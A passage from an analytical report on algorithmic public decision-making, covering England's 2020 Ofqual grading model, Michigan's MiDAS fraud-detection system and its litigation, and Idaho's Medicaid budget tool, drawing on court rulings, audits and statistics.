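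Ofqual regarded errors of this kind as fair because they did not favour any group, and it wrote that its approach "ensures fairness through equity of treatment". That is a defensible way to judge a national grading system, but it is much less persuasive to a pupil who has lost a university place, because a stranger's overly high grade does not help her. Using teachers' grades would have been unfair to individuals in another way, since a pupil's result would have depended on how generous her teachers were. Ofqual had to choose between these kinds of unfairness, and it could not have settled that choice by testing.

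### The grades of 13 August

The calculated grades were lower than the teachers' grades for 39.1% of A-level entries in England, or about 281,000. Most fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. Only 2.2% rose. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. That figure measures agreement with teachers whose grades Ofqual considered too high, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong, however, since overall results were still better than in 2019.

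The improvement was uneven. The table shows the percentage of A-level entries graded A or above in schools and colleges with entries in each year from 2018 to 2020.

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Secondary comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
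| Sixth-form, further education and tertiary colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |
| Other | 24.4 | 28.0 | +3.6 |

The small-class exemption probably explains much of this. Fee-paying schools tend to have smaller A-level classes and to teach more of the subjects that few pupils take, while sixth-form colleges often enter large numbers. The results by subject show the effect. In Latin, 72% of schools had so few entries that pupils received their teachers' grades, and the share of results at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In mathematics, only 9% of schools were exempt, and the difference was 0.4 percentage points.

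At grade C or above, comprehensives improved by 2.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.3 points at independent schools. Ofqual pointed out that results for different types of school vary from year to year. But the most competitive university places usually require As and A*s, and at those grades the gap between independent schools and other schools had grown.

### Warnings and the route of appeal

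While developing the model, Ofqual took advice from a panel of assessment and statistical experts and received more than 12,500 responses to its first consultation. In a later consultation, 89% of respondents supported the model's aims, and 54% agreed that statistical predictions should carry more weight than teachers' grades. But respondents were commenting on principles and had not seen how the model would affect particular schools.

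In July 2020 the House of Commons Education Committee warned that the system could disadvantage poorer pupils, some ethnic minorities and pupils with special educational needs. It urged Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could examine it. Ofqual published the detailed explanation on 13 August, the day of the A-level results (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). In April the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, had offered two experts to help. They did not take part because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society thought too restrictive.

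The clearest warning came from Scotland, which published its results on 4 August. The Scottish exam authority had lowered about a quarter of teachers' grades and cut pass rates for Highers, the main university entrance exams, more than twice as much in the poorest areas as in the richest. After a week of protest, the Scottish government restored the teachers' grades, but England still released its algorithm's grades two days later.

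Ofqual knew that some pupils would receive lower grades than they would have earned, and wrote that giving a significant proportion of pupils too low a grade would do far more harm than giving too high a grade. A good appeals process might have corrected some of these mistakes, but the grounds for appeal were narrow. Ofqual's guide for pupils and parents, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), dealt with appeals by pupils separately from appeals by schools over how the boards had operated the model. Pupils could not challenge their teachers' judgement of their grade or rank, and had to rely on their school to appeal for them. A school could appeal if the boards had used the wrong data or if something exceptional, such as a change from single-sex to mixed teaching, made its past results a poor guide. The outstanding biology pupil in the example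 had no grounds for appeal, because the boards had applied the model correctly.

Ofqual expected appeals to change fewer grades than in a normal year. It compensated by basing its predictions on previous years' grades as they stood after appeals and reviews, which slightly raised results for everyone. This kept the national figures fair to the 2020 pupils as a group, but it did not help individual pupils who were given the wrong grade.

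Shortly before results day, Williamson promised that pupils could use their mock exam marks as grounds for appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Pupils could also try to improve their grades in the autumn exams, but these came too late for most who wanted to start university that year.

### The legal claims that never reached court

Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student from west London, prepared a claim with help from Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and the law. Good Law Project, another campaign group, supported several other students. Their arguments concerned Ofqual's powers, data protection and discrimination.

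The Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009 requires Ofqual to try to ensure that qualifications reliably indicate knowledge, skills and understanding, and that they indicate a consistent level of attainment over time. The students' lawyers argued that a grade based largely on a school's past results reflected the school's record, not what the pupil knew. Ofqual could reply that the teachers' ranking did reflect each pupil's ability, and that inflated grades would not have indicated a consistent level of attainment. Williamson's direction also gave Ofqual some support, though the Act only required it to have regard to the government's policy, not necessarily to follow it.

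This was probably the students' most promising argument, because English judges avoid settling disputes between statisticians but decide what an Act of Parliament means. A court could have accepted every figure in Ofqual's tests and still found that the model did not measure what the law required. It might equally have concluded that no method could satisfy both objectives in a year without exams, and that Ofqual was entitled to balance them.

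The data protection claim relied partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, the restriction on fully automated decisions that the Dutch court had left unresolved in the SyRI case. Ofqual maintained that the grades were not fully automated because teachers and exam board staff took part. But teachers had supplied their rankings in June and had no say in the grades issued in August. A court would have had to decide whether human input at the beginning was enough or someone also needed the power to change the result.

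The lawyers also relied on the GDPR's requirements that personal data be accurate and processed fairly. Ofqual had rejected a model that would have predicted each pupil's grade from that pupil's own earlier results, partly because this "might be considered akin to profiling". The model it chose used those results only to describe groups, but it still produced a grade for each pupil.

A claim under the public sector equality duty would have been harder to win. The Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police on 11 August for failing to investigate possible bias, but Ofqual had investigated possible bias at length. The students could have argued that Ofqual should have examined the small-class exemption before launch. Even then, the most obvious inequality was between types of school, and neither family income nor attendance at a state school is a protected characteristic under the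 Equality Act.

### Withdrawal and grade inflation

On 17 August the government announced that pupils would receive the grades their teachers had given them, but could keep a calculated grade if it was higher. GCSE pupils, whose results were due three days later, never had to rely on the model alone. Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), which had explained the system to schools, now carries a notice that the decision superseded it.

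*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over automated systems, credits students with forcing the withdrawal. The protests were important, but so were the reversal in Scotland, the collapse of the plan for appeals and the threat of litigation, and there is no reliable way to separate their effects. By the time of the withdrawal, many universities had given away places that applicants had lost under the calculated grades.

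The change produced the grade inflation that Ofqual had feared. Since pupils received the higher of their two grades, the share of A-level entries at A or above must have been at least 37.7%, about one and a half times the 2019 share. The share had changed by one percentage point the year before. The change also restored the differences between strict and generous teachers. A pupil with a strict teacher now had a lower grade than an equally able pupil with a generous one, unless she was among the few whose calculated grade was higher than their teacher's.

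In September Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the regulator had originally advised the government to hold exams with social distancing. He accepted that it had been a fundamental mistake to think the public would find the calculated grades acceptable. Ofqual had been trying to carry out a government policy that probably no statistical model could have delivered in a way that satisfied individual pupils. But it had also told the public that it had taken "all possible steps" to make the process fair, which was hard to reconcile with the limited right of appeal.

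No outside body had been responsible for approving the model. The day before A-level results came out, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics in the UK, said its role did not include regulating how public bodies use models in their operations. Two days later, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked the office to review the models, and it agreed. According to *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020), the review did not examine individual results or whether the policy had been right.

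The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), published in March, covered all four nations of the UK. The reviewers thought that the exam regulators had acted with integrity in very difficult circumstances. They also found that people had placed too much confidence in a model's ability to predict one grade for each pupil in each subject while maintaining national standards and treating every group fairly. The regulators had not fully explained the uncertainty in the results. The office's announcement of the review, *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* (2021), added a concern that public bodies would now avoid statistical models altogether for fear of a similar backlash.

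## Michigan's MiDAS system for finding unemployment fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for people who had lied to get benefits. Until August 2015 the software could also issue fraud findings, calculate penalties and start collecting the money, sometimes with little or no staff involvement. The court records describe no test before launch of how often MiDAS would wrongly find fraud or whether people would receive its notices, whereas Ofqual had tested its grading model on past results and published the errors.

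Three lawsuits produced most of what we know about the system.

| Lawsuit | Defendants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Zynda v. Arwood*, filed in 2015 | State officials | Settlement in 2017, in which the agency agreed to review its fraud findings |
| *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in 2015 | The agency | Ruling in 2022 that the state could owe damages, then a $20 million settlement with final approval in 2024 |
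| *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*, filed in 2017 | Officials and contractors | Class action refused in 2020; last two officials given immunity in 2023, with claims against two companies still pending |

Both cases settled without a trial, so much of the evidence comes from documents and testimony that judges summarised when deciding whether claims could go ahead.

### From a wage report to a finding of fraud

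Under Michigan law, a person commits benefit fraud by intentionally misstating or omitting a material fact and being overpaid as a result. An honest mistake is not fraud, even if the person has to repay the money. To find fraud, the agency had to decide whether the misstatement or omission was intentional.

In December 2020, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* in the *Cahoo* case. In it, he described how MiDAS looked for fraud. Some investigations began when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by saying that the worker had quit. Others began with data matching, in which MiDAS compared the benefits each person had received with the wages employers reported every quarter. It could look back six years.

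The agency asked employers to break down the quarter's wages by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks, the same kind of income averaging used in Robodebt. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency calculated that it had overpaid her by $362 in each of those weeks, or $4,706 in all. She cited the identical weekly amounts as evidence of averaging.

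MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. The first question was whether they had intentionally given false information, and the second was "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" People had to choose from eight answers to the second question. Their choice determined the result through a "logic tree", a fixed series of if-then rules.

| Response to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
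| They needed the money | Fraud |
| Someone else had filed the claim or reported to the agency for them | Fraud |
| They had reported net pay instead of gross, had not yet been paid, had misunderstood the rules or had thought their employer would report the wages | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | No automatic decision |
| No reply within 10 days (online) or 14 days (by post) | Fraud |

Answering "no" to the first question made no difference. If a woman's husband had correctly filed her claim and she truthfully said so, she was guilty of fraud under the rules. The form had no answer that let people say they had met the conditions for benefits. Clayton Tierney, the agency's manager for the project, testified that the agency already presumed an overpayment, and probably fraud, before it sent the form.

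Most of the automatic fraud findings that federal officials later examined resulted from a claimant's failure to reply. Not replying is weak evidence of intent to defraud, since a person may have moved house, missed an email or not understood the form. MiDAS had no way to tell these people from those who were hiding something.

Employees could carry out every stage except generating the questionnaire. The case file showed an employee's name, or the word "batch" if the software had moved the case forward. Employees who made the decision applied the same logic trees as the software. Their involvement did little to protect people who had not replied, because the rules required both employees and the software to find fraud in those cases.

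### Notices in unused accounts

People who had chosen paperless communication received the questionnaire in their online accounts. MiDAS sent them a general email that asked them to check the account but did not mention eligibility or fraud. Many had stopped receiving benefits months or years earlier and had little reason to log in.

The agency mailed the questionnaire to others at their last known address. It did not check whether these addresses were current, and MiDAS kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned.

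Michelle Davison's case shows how easily the process could go wrong. In October 2014 the agency mailed a questionnaire to her old address in Flint, and a later notice to the same address came back undeliverable. In December she phoned to unlock her account and gave the address of a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, but in January it sent a finding of fraud to the shelter. Davison said she learned of the finding only when the government took her tax refund, though she admitted she did not check her mail consistently.

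After finding fraud, MiDAS issued three notices. The first explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the person. The second stated that the person had misled the agency but did not explain why the agency believed this was intentional. It had the same title and form number as the first, often with a different case number. The third demanded payment.

For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment, and interest was 1% a month. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380, for a total of $35,475. Stephen Geskey, a senior agency official, said that no other state had such a high penalty and that most charged 10% to 15%.

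People had 30 days to appeal, but the notices did not tell them that they could appeal later if they had a good reason. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS issued requests to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

The agency could partly answer complaints about notice. Claimants were responsible for keeping their contact details up to date, and some had more warning than they remembered. Someone logged in to Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. This made her a less convincing plaintiff, but it does not explain why the agency's emails about fraud accusations were so uninformative.

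### What the contractors advised

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had strong financial reasons to pursue fraud more aggressively. The state's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's (2024) *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state auditor also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

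Lawson examined the contractors' work in a second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, advised the agency and later managed the project. It recommended averaging wages when the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible information about earnings. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which employees were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. To help do this, it suggested removing some of the innocent explanations from the questionnaire.

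But CSG also recommended safeguards. It wanted the form's title to make clear that the agency was investigating fraud, and the form to state the possible overpayment and penalty. It also wanted an examiner to review the software's recommended decision. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software, which would have encouraged them to agree, but someone would at least have looked at the case.

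The agency adopted averaging and a harsher questionnaire, but not these safeguards. Its new form told people less than the old one, which had included facts about the allegation and warned that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud. Anyone comparing the two forms before launch could have noticed this without running the software.

FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its existing product for the agency. It agreed to configure "almost all aspects" of MiDAS and to develop letter templates that complied with legal requirements for delivery. The agency supplied the logic trees, and its witnesses testified that no contractor had decided the wording of the questionnaires and notices. The state paid FAST more than $51 million between 2011 and 2020, according to the Sugar Law Center's *He took down Michigan’s unemployment system. Now, he’s struggling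 to fix it*.

The agency expected MiDAS to make fraud decisions faster and better, but the court rulings give no estimate of how much money it expected to save. In a 2023 dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (published by FindLaw), federal appeals judge Alice Batchelder wrote that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it was using MiDAS. That figure does not measure savings or show how much of the increase came from valid penalties.

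The legal clause in FAST's contract is the closest thing in these rulings to a pre-deployment check of the notices. It put a duty on the supplier, but it does not show that anyone tested whether real claimants would open the email, understand the form and reply in time. A pilot could have measured this by counting replies and then phoning a sample of the people who had not replied. It would also have shown how many fraud findings were based only on a failure to reply.

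Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, testified that the agency knew before she took over that the forms might be deficient. Geskey, her adviser, repeatedly recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud, but Moffett-Massey kept both the logic trees and the forms. The rulings do not establish that anyone raised these concerns before the launch.

### Auditors, federal officials and the first settlement

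In April 2015 a group of claimants filed *Zynda v. Arwood* in federal court, arguing that the agency's fraud procedures violated the Constitution. In July Michigan's auditor general reported that the agency was not handling undelivered mail effectively. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August.

It is hard to tell which of these events was decisive. According to Batchelder, the agency said it had discovered false findings of fraud. The agency denied that it was reacting to the US Department of Labor, which had just found out about the automated system and warned that it was illegal.

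In November the department concluded that the agency had violated federal social security law in six ways. Among other things, the agency had found people guilty without an employee assessing their credibility and intent, relied on estimated wages, and failed to explain its suspicions. The auditor general reached similar conclusions in April 2016. He gave his most serious rating to the agency's failure to gather and consider evidence and its failure to tell claimants the reasons for its findings.

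The auditor also found that the agency failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the phone number on its notices. According to Batchelder, people who appealed could find that the agency's information on their case was not available at the hearing. She added that the agency later began sending its reasons privately to the administrative judges, and took judges who objected off these appeals.

The *Zynda* settlement took effect on 2 February 2017. The claimants' side included the United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal organisation in Detroit. WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that the state said the agreement formalised practices the state had already adopted after ending automatic findings. The agency agreed to suspend collections under the automated system and review its earlier fraud findings. Michigan later passed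 a law against finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy.

The settlement gave people a way to get the fraud findings against them reversed, but it did not compensate them for losses such as a foreclosed home or a bankruptcy. *Bauserman* and *Cahoo* were mainly about those losses.

### What the 93% figure measures

A state review of 22,427 automatic findings of fraud concluded that 93% of them, or about 20,900, involved no fraud. This is the source of the common claim that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. Batchelder wrote that the auditor general had selected the cases and that others had since questioned the figure.

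Carr gives 93% as the error rate of the whole system, but that figure comes from a review of 22,427 automatic findings. The state's list of 67,740 people included everyone whose fraud case had involved MiDAS in any way, even if an employee had decided it. The review does not show how many of the employees' decisions were wrong, so the 93% rate cannot be applied to the whole list to conclude that about 63,000 people were wrongly accused.

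The automatic findings were also unusually likely to be overturned on review because so many of them depended on a person's failure to reply. In the review required by the *Zynda* settlement, the agency's examiners overturned every such finding. The press had reported the 93% figure by January 2017, before that settlement, so it came from an earlier round of reviews. If the earlier reviewers took the same approach, the 93% measures how often the agency lacked evidence of fraud, which is not quite the same as how often people had reported everything correctly.

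Kristen Mendyk conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. If so, she was not guilty of fraud, though she may still have owed some of the money. However, she later signed an agreement in bankruptcy proceedings in which she admitted fraud and promised to pay $6,793.70.

The court rulings give no separate reversal rate for cases in which employees took part. The *Cahoo* plaintiffs argued that at least half of all findings were wrong. If they were right and each person had only one finding, there would have been at least 33,870 wrong findings, about 13,000 of them outside the 22,427 automatic ones. The error rate among the remaining 45,313 cases would then be at least 29%. This calculation rests on one side's claim, but it shows that the rate in those cases could have been far below 93% and still unacceptable.

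It is also unclear how many findings were automatic. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automatic. If each person had one finding, that would be about 10,000, less than half the number in the review. Some people had several findings, which may explain part of the gap, and the two counts may also have defined "automatic" differently. In Mendyk's file, "batch" moved cases from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but the agency's witness said an examiner had made the decisions.

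### Bauserman and the six-month deadline

Grant Bauserman received benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund on 16 June 2015 while his case was unresolved. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had not misled anyone, and it later returned the money.

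Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015, three weeks before the agency cleared him. A person suing the state for this kind of harm had to act within six months, and the agency argued that this period began with the notice of December 2014. In 2017 the state's Court of Appeals ruled that the claims were too late.

On that view, Bauserman's time would have run out in early June 2015, about two weeks before the state took anything from him. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed the decision in April 2019. It held that the harm occurred, and the six months began, when the state first took a person's property.

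This saved Bauserman's claim but excluded many other people. Because he sued on 9 September 2015, the class could include only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, Legal News reports. By then MiDAS had been running for 17 months. Mendyk, for example, had started losing money in May 2014. Such a short deadline was hard to meet for people who did not understand what was happening to them, and the agency's own notices had contributed to their confusion.

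When the case returned to the Michigan Court of Appeals, the court noted that Chief Justice Bridget McCormack had doubted whether such strict deadlines should apply to constitutional claims at all. Her doubts did not change the outcome for people who had missed the deadline.

### Damages for a constitutional breach

The agency next argued that the state could not owe damages for denying people due process. Michigan's constitution guarantees due process but has no clause allowing people to claim money when the state denies it. The agency also pointed out that claimants could already appeal under unemployment law.

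The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that a right without a remedy is not really a right. Courts can therefore award damages against the state for breaching the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right in question or another branch has already provided a remedy that protects it at least as well as a lawsuit would.

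Neither exception applied. An ordinary benefits appeal could decide whether Bauserman owed the money, but he was challenging how the state had taken it. He still had a claim even though he had got the money back. The majority also held that the state could be liable for its employees' actions even if they were not following an official policy.

Justice David Viviano objected that only the legislature should decide when people can claim damages for constitutional violations. He thought the majority's test gave lawmakers little guidance, since a remedy would count as adequate only if the judges would have chosen it. Justice Elizabeth Welch, who joined the majority, wanted to limit such claims to the rights in the constitution's first article, which include due process. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, a guide to suing the state over these violations, says the court also held that governmental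 immunity is no defence to the claims.

The ruling was important for future claimants, but it did not establish that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. At this stage the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the case settled before the plaintiffs had to prove them.

The legislature set aside $20 million for the settlement in September 2022, and Judge Douglas Shapiro gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). He congratulated the lawyers on recovering "100 percent" or better for the people they could represent, given the limits the Supreme Court had set. Bridge Michigan reports that more than 3,000 people were due a share. The average share was therefore less than $6,700 before any legal fees.

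Those 3,000 were fewer than one in 20 of the people on the state's list. Some of the others did not have a good claim, and many had already gotten their money back. But under the deadline, two people with the same false finding and the same losses could be treated differently because the state had taken money from one of them a few weeks earlier.

### Cahoo and the limits of a class action

Cahoo and four other named plaintiffs originally sued 19 agency employees and three contractors in federal court on many different claims. By December 2020 only the due process claim was left, against five officials, FAST and CSG.

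Lawson found strong evidence that MiDAS's built-in procedures "failed to satisfy rudimentary due process requirements". The questionnaires did not tell people what they had supposedly done, and the emails did not indicate that the matter was urgent. He thought averaging wages could be a reasonable way to start an investigation into overpayment, but that finding fraud on that basis alone was neither fair nor impartial.

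Even so, the District Court refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone on the state's list, because the cases differed. Some people had received confusing notices and others none, and some had been victims of averaging while others had faced an employer's objection. Under due process law, a person who knew about the accusation might have no claim even if the official notice was inadequate, so the court would have had to ask what each person knew.

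Lawson thought a class action might have suited people the agency had found guilty of fraud only because they did not reply. But the plaintiffs in that group had complications of their own, including failing to list this lawsuit as an asset when they declared bankruptcy. In 2021, another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, asked to take over as the class representative, but the courts turned her down because she had waited almost four years.

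MiDAS had applied the same rules to tens of thousands of people, but that did not make their legal claims the same. The defendants were under much less pressure because they now faced only a handful of individual claims.

### Why the officials won immunity

In 2019 the federal appeals court refused to grant the MiDAS officials qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right clearly established in earlier law. The plaintiffs had alleged that the agency stopped people's benefits without notice or a hearing, which courts had long held to be unconstitutional. The judges wrote that "MiDAS did not create itself" and were not persuaded by the argument that software had made the decisions.

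On 15 June 2023 the appeals court granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey, the last two officials in the case. The evidence now showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency found them guilty of fraud. It took their money or denied them new benefits only months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that no earlier case had clearly established that this was unconstitutional, but he did not decide whether it was.

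Sutton agreed that MiDAS was hard to defend as policy and that it made no sense to let a computer program decide what a claimant had intended. But he would have reached the same result if employees had handled every step. The lower court had linked the two officials only to the contents of the questionnaires and notices, so failures to deliver mail or answer the phone could not count against them.

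Batchelder disagreed with the majority and thought the case should go to a jury. In her view, the plaintiffs lost their rights when the agency declared them guilty and imposed penalties, not when it later collected the money. Before that, their only possible warning was the questionnaire, and the chance to appeal came too late. Her account of how MiDAS worked is more realistic, because the finding itself created the debt and anyone who missed the notice could not stop collection.

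### The claims against the vendors

FAST and CSG argued that the plaintiffs had no basis for suing them because the agency had made all the decisions. Lawson rejected this argument in December 2020. To bring a claim in federal court, the plaintiffs needed to show only that their injuries were "fairly traceable" to the companies, which is much easier than proving that the companies were legally to blame.

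FAST had built the system and agreed to develop the templates for its letters. The District Court held that FAST could not avoid the suit by saying it had followed the state's instructions. The case against CSG was less clear, because giving advice that a client is free to reject might not be enough to make a company liable. But CSG had also managed the project, monitored its performance and carried out cost-benefit analyses, and Lawson thought this work should have alerted it to possible constitutional problems.

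In 2021 Lawson declined to rule for the plaintiffs without a trial because the parties still disagreed about important facts. The ruling on the vendors therefore shows that a company can be sued over a government system it helped build, but not that either company was liable or that suppliers must refuse to build software they think is unlawful.

Accounts differ on whether *Cahoo* is still open. In its June 2023 decision, the appeals court stated that the claims against two private defendants, FAST and CSG, "remain pending", so the decision did not end the case. It is the latest *Cahoo* ruling discussed here, and it does not show whether those claims later went to trial, settled or ended another way.

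Michigan hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS, and the agency hoped to have the new system working by 2025. A union and a group of claimants brought a separate lawsuit accusing the agency of automatically denying or clawing back benefits. A federal judge dismissed some of their claims in March 2025 (Ferguson, 2025, *Mich. Residents, Some Claims Cut From Frozen Benefits Case*). The judge found that the constitution did not protect temporary pandemic benefits as a right and that the claimants had received proper notice when their benefits ended.

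## Formulas for home care hours in Idaho and Arkansas

The states run Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, with a large share of federal money. Disabled people who qualify for a place in an institution can often choose paid help at home instead, with tasks such as dressing, bathing and eating. Idaho and Arkansas used formulas to ration this help. A mistake could leave a disabled person without enough help to eat or wash, although the formulas, unlike Michigan's MiDAS, were not used to accuse anyone.

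People who lost help sued and won in both states, on different grounds. In Idaho, a federal judge examined how officials had built the formula and found it too unreliable to satisfy due process. In Arkansas, state courts stopped a formula because officials had not properly notified the public about it, so the courts never had to decide whether it measured people's needs accurately.

### The case for a formula

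A formula gives the same amount to any two people with the same recorded needs and lets a state predict and limit its spending. In *Court Ordered Information*, the Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that the federal Medicaid agency approved its home care programme on the understanding that the department would allocate hours with an "objective tool". When lawyers for recipients later suggested returning to nurses' judgement, a federal official replied that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

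This argument is reasonable, since nobody should get fewer hours because a stricter nurse visited. But a formula still depends on judgement. An assessor has to decide whether a person needs "limited" or "extensive" help with eating, and two assessors may disagree. A formula applied consistently can also give everyone too few hours.

The argument about cost has limits too. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by the lawyers who sued the state, cites the Arkansas department's own estimates. A person on the home care programme cost Medicaid an average of $18,170 in total, including $8,504 for the programme's home services, while a person in an institution cost $50,100. Cutting the home services by a fifth would save about $1,700 per person, so one move into an institution, which costs about $31,930 more, would cancel the savings from about 19 people.

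### How Idaho's budget tool worked

Idaho's programme for adults with developmental disabilities had about 3,600 participants. Each year an assessor visited the person, spoke to a guardian or relative and filled in a form of about six pages. The assessor then typed the answers into software called the budget tool, which turned them into dollars:

annual budget = constant + the sum of the adjustments for each answer

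In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gave an example of the calculation. For one woman in 2011–12, the software started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. This brought the figure to $30,167.94 before other adjustments. The software allowed more money if an assessor recorded that someone needed "total support" with toileting rather than "assistance".

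The person had to draw up a plan of services that cost no more than the resulting budget, and a state employee then approved or rejected the plan.

In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare changed the constant, variables and weights in its budget formula, and many people's budgets fell. The department's letters gave the new amount but did not explain the decrease, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2015). In the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs alleged that some budgets had dropped by up to 42% and that the department regarded its method as secret.

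### Four-fifths of the records went unused

The department built the tool from 2009 and 2010 records of participants' assessments and Medicaid spending on their care. A formula fitted to these records estimates what the state used to spend on people with similar answers. It cannot show whether that spending was enough, so if the state had underfunded a particular need, the formula's estimates for people with that need would also be too low.

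Most of the records turned out to be useless.

| Reason for losing records | Records left |
|---|---|
| Starting total | 3,512 |
| Plainly wrong (about 1,300) | About 2,210 |
| Medicaid number matched nothing in the department's systems (643) | About 1,570 |
| Incomplete or unbelievable information, such as a budget of $24 million | 998 |
| Missing assessment data, so the statistical software could not use the record | 733 |

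The department did not use 79% of the original sample of 3,512 records. Winmill put the figure at 66%, which is correct only for the records left after the department had thrown out the first 1,300.

The department argued that its final sample was still statistically significant. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested further unknown ones and poor quality control. A sample of 733 can be large enough for reliable estimates if the lost records resemble the remaining ones, but here they did not, and a larger sample missing the same kinds of records would have had the same problem. The department's own analyst, Derrick Snow, found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because its offices had been changing their record-keeping.

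Department staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed, but money one person leaves unspent does not help another whose budget is too low.

The department knew it needed to recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. It had also never counted the people with inadequate budgets or checked whether the tool was reducing budgets arbitrarily. A manager, Jean Christensen, testified that the department had always meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

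Employees could at one time review the tool's budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. That percentage can't be applied to the whole programme, because the people whose budgets were reviewed probably had better reasons than most to want a review. But it was still a clear warning, and the department later abolished this form of review.

### How statistics became a constitutional question

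American judges decide how much protection due process requires by weighing the person's interest against the government's. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to take something away wrongly, and whether extra safeguards would help. Evidence about a formula's errors helps them judge that risk. Winmill held that the budget tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and so violates due process.

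He did not have to settle a dispute between statisticians to reach this conclusion, because the most damaging facts came from the department's own staff and documents. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool, and he left that for the parties to negotiate.

A good appeals process might have made up for some of the errors, but Idaho's was very hard to use:

- Two managers reviewed the first appeals. They could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that the department had never defined.
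- If they refused, they did not say why.
- Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them.
- The department did not pay anyone specifically to help with an appeal. A service coordinator testified that preparation took hours, that a hearing usually lasted another two to four, and that none of her clients could have managed alone.
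- The department would not allow a key scoring booklet at hearings because a publisher held the copyright, although a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

Winmill had already rejected two versions of the budget notice because they did not properly explain why a budget had fallen. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget neither took away anyone's property nor triggered the right to a fair hearing. The appeals court upheld the ban on cutting budgets without proper notice. In 2016 Winmill rejected a third version, which let an assessor tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" an improvement without explaining how she knew.

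The plaintiffs argued that any cut made for budgetary reasons would put them at serious risk of ending up in an institution, but Winmill refused to rule that this was always so. He accepted that the state could limit spending and wrote that he was "not requiring perfection". He gave the department 90 days to file plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, defining "health and safety", letting people use the booklet in appeals, and making sure everyone had a suitable person to help them.

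### Idaho's missed deadlines

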